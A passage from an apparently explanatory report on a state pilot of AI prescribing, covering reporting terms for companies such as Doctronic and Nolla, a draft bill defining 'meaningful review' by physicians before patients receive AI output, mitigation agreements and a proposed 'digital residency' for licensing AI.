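Doctronic's pilot needs these terms at least as much as Nolla's does, since its formulary includes far more dangerous drugs. The decision on an extension gave the Office a chance to add a pass mark, a 24-hour reporting deadline and a time limit for Phase Two reviews. If the Office did so, it does not appear to have published the new terms.

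### The state's own definition of review

On November 24, the Office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft bill for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the AI's output for a particular patient before the patient receives it, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count, nor does a review by a clinician who has too many cases, too little time or too little information.

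Phase One meets that definition if the physicians have enough time and information, but Phases Two and Three do not. The draft would allow systems that fall outside the definition only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. In the draft, the Office therefore accepts much of what the board and the American College of Physicians have said about later review, while remaining free to permit AI prescribing without prior review.

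The draft could also leave a company whose AI had worked well having to bring back full physician review or stop when its agreement ends. Agreements can last three years at most under the current Act. As one possible solution, the Office's slides to the board suggest licensing an AI somewhat like a physician. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the Division would then enforce the rules against the AI as it does against doctors.
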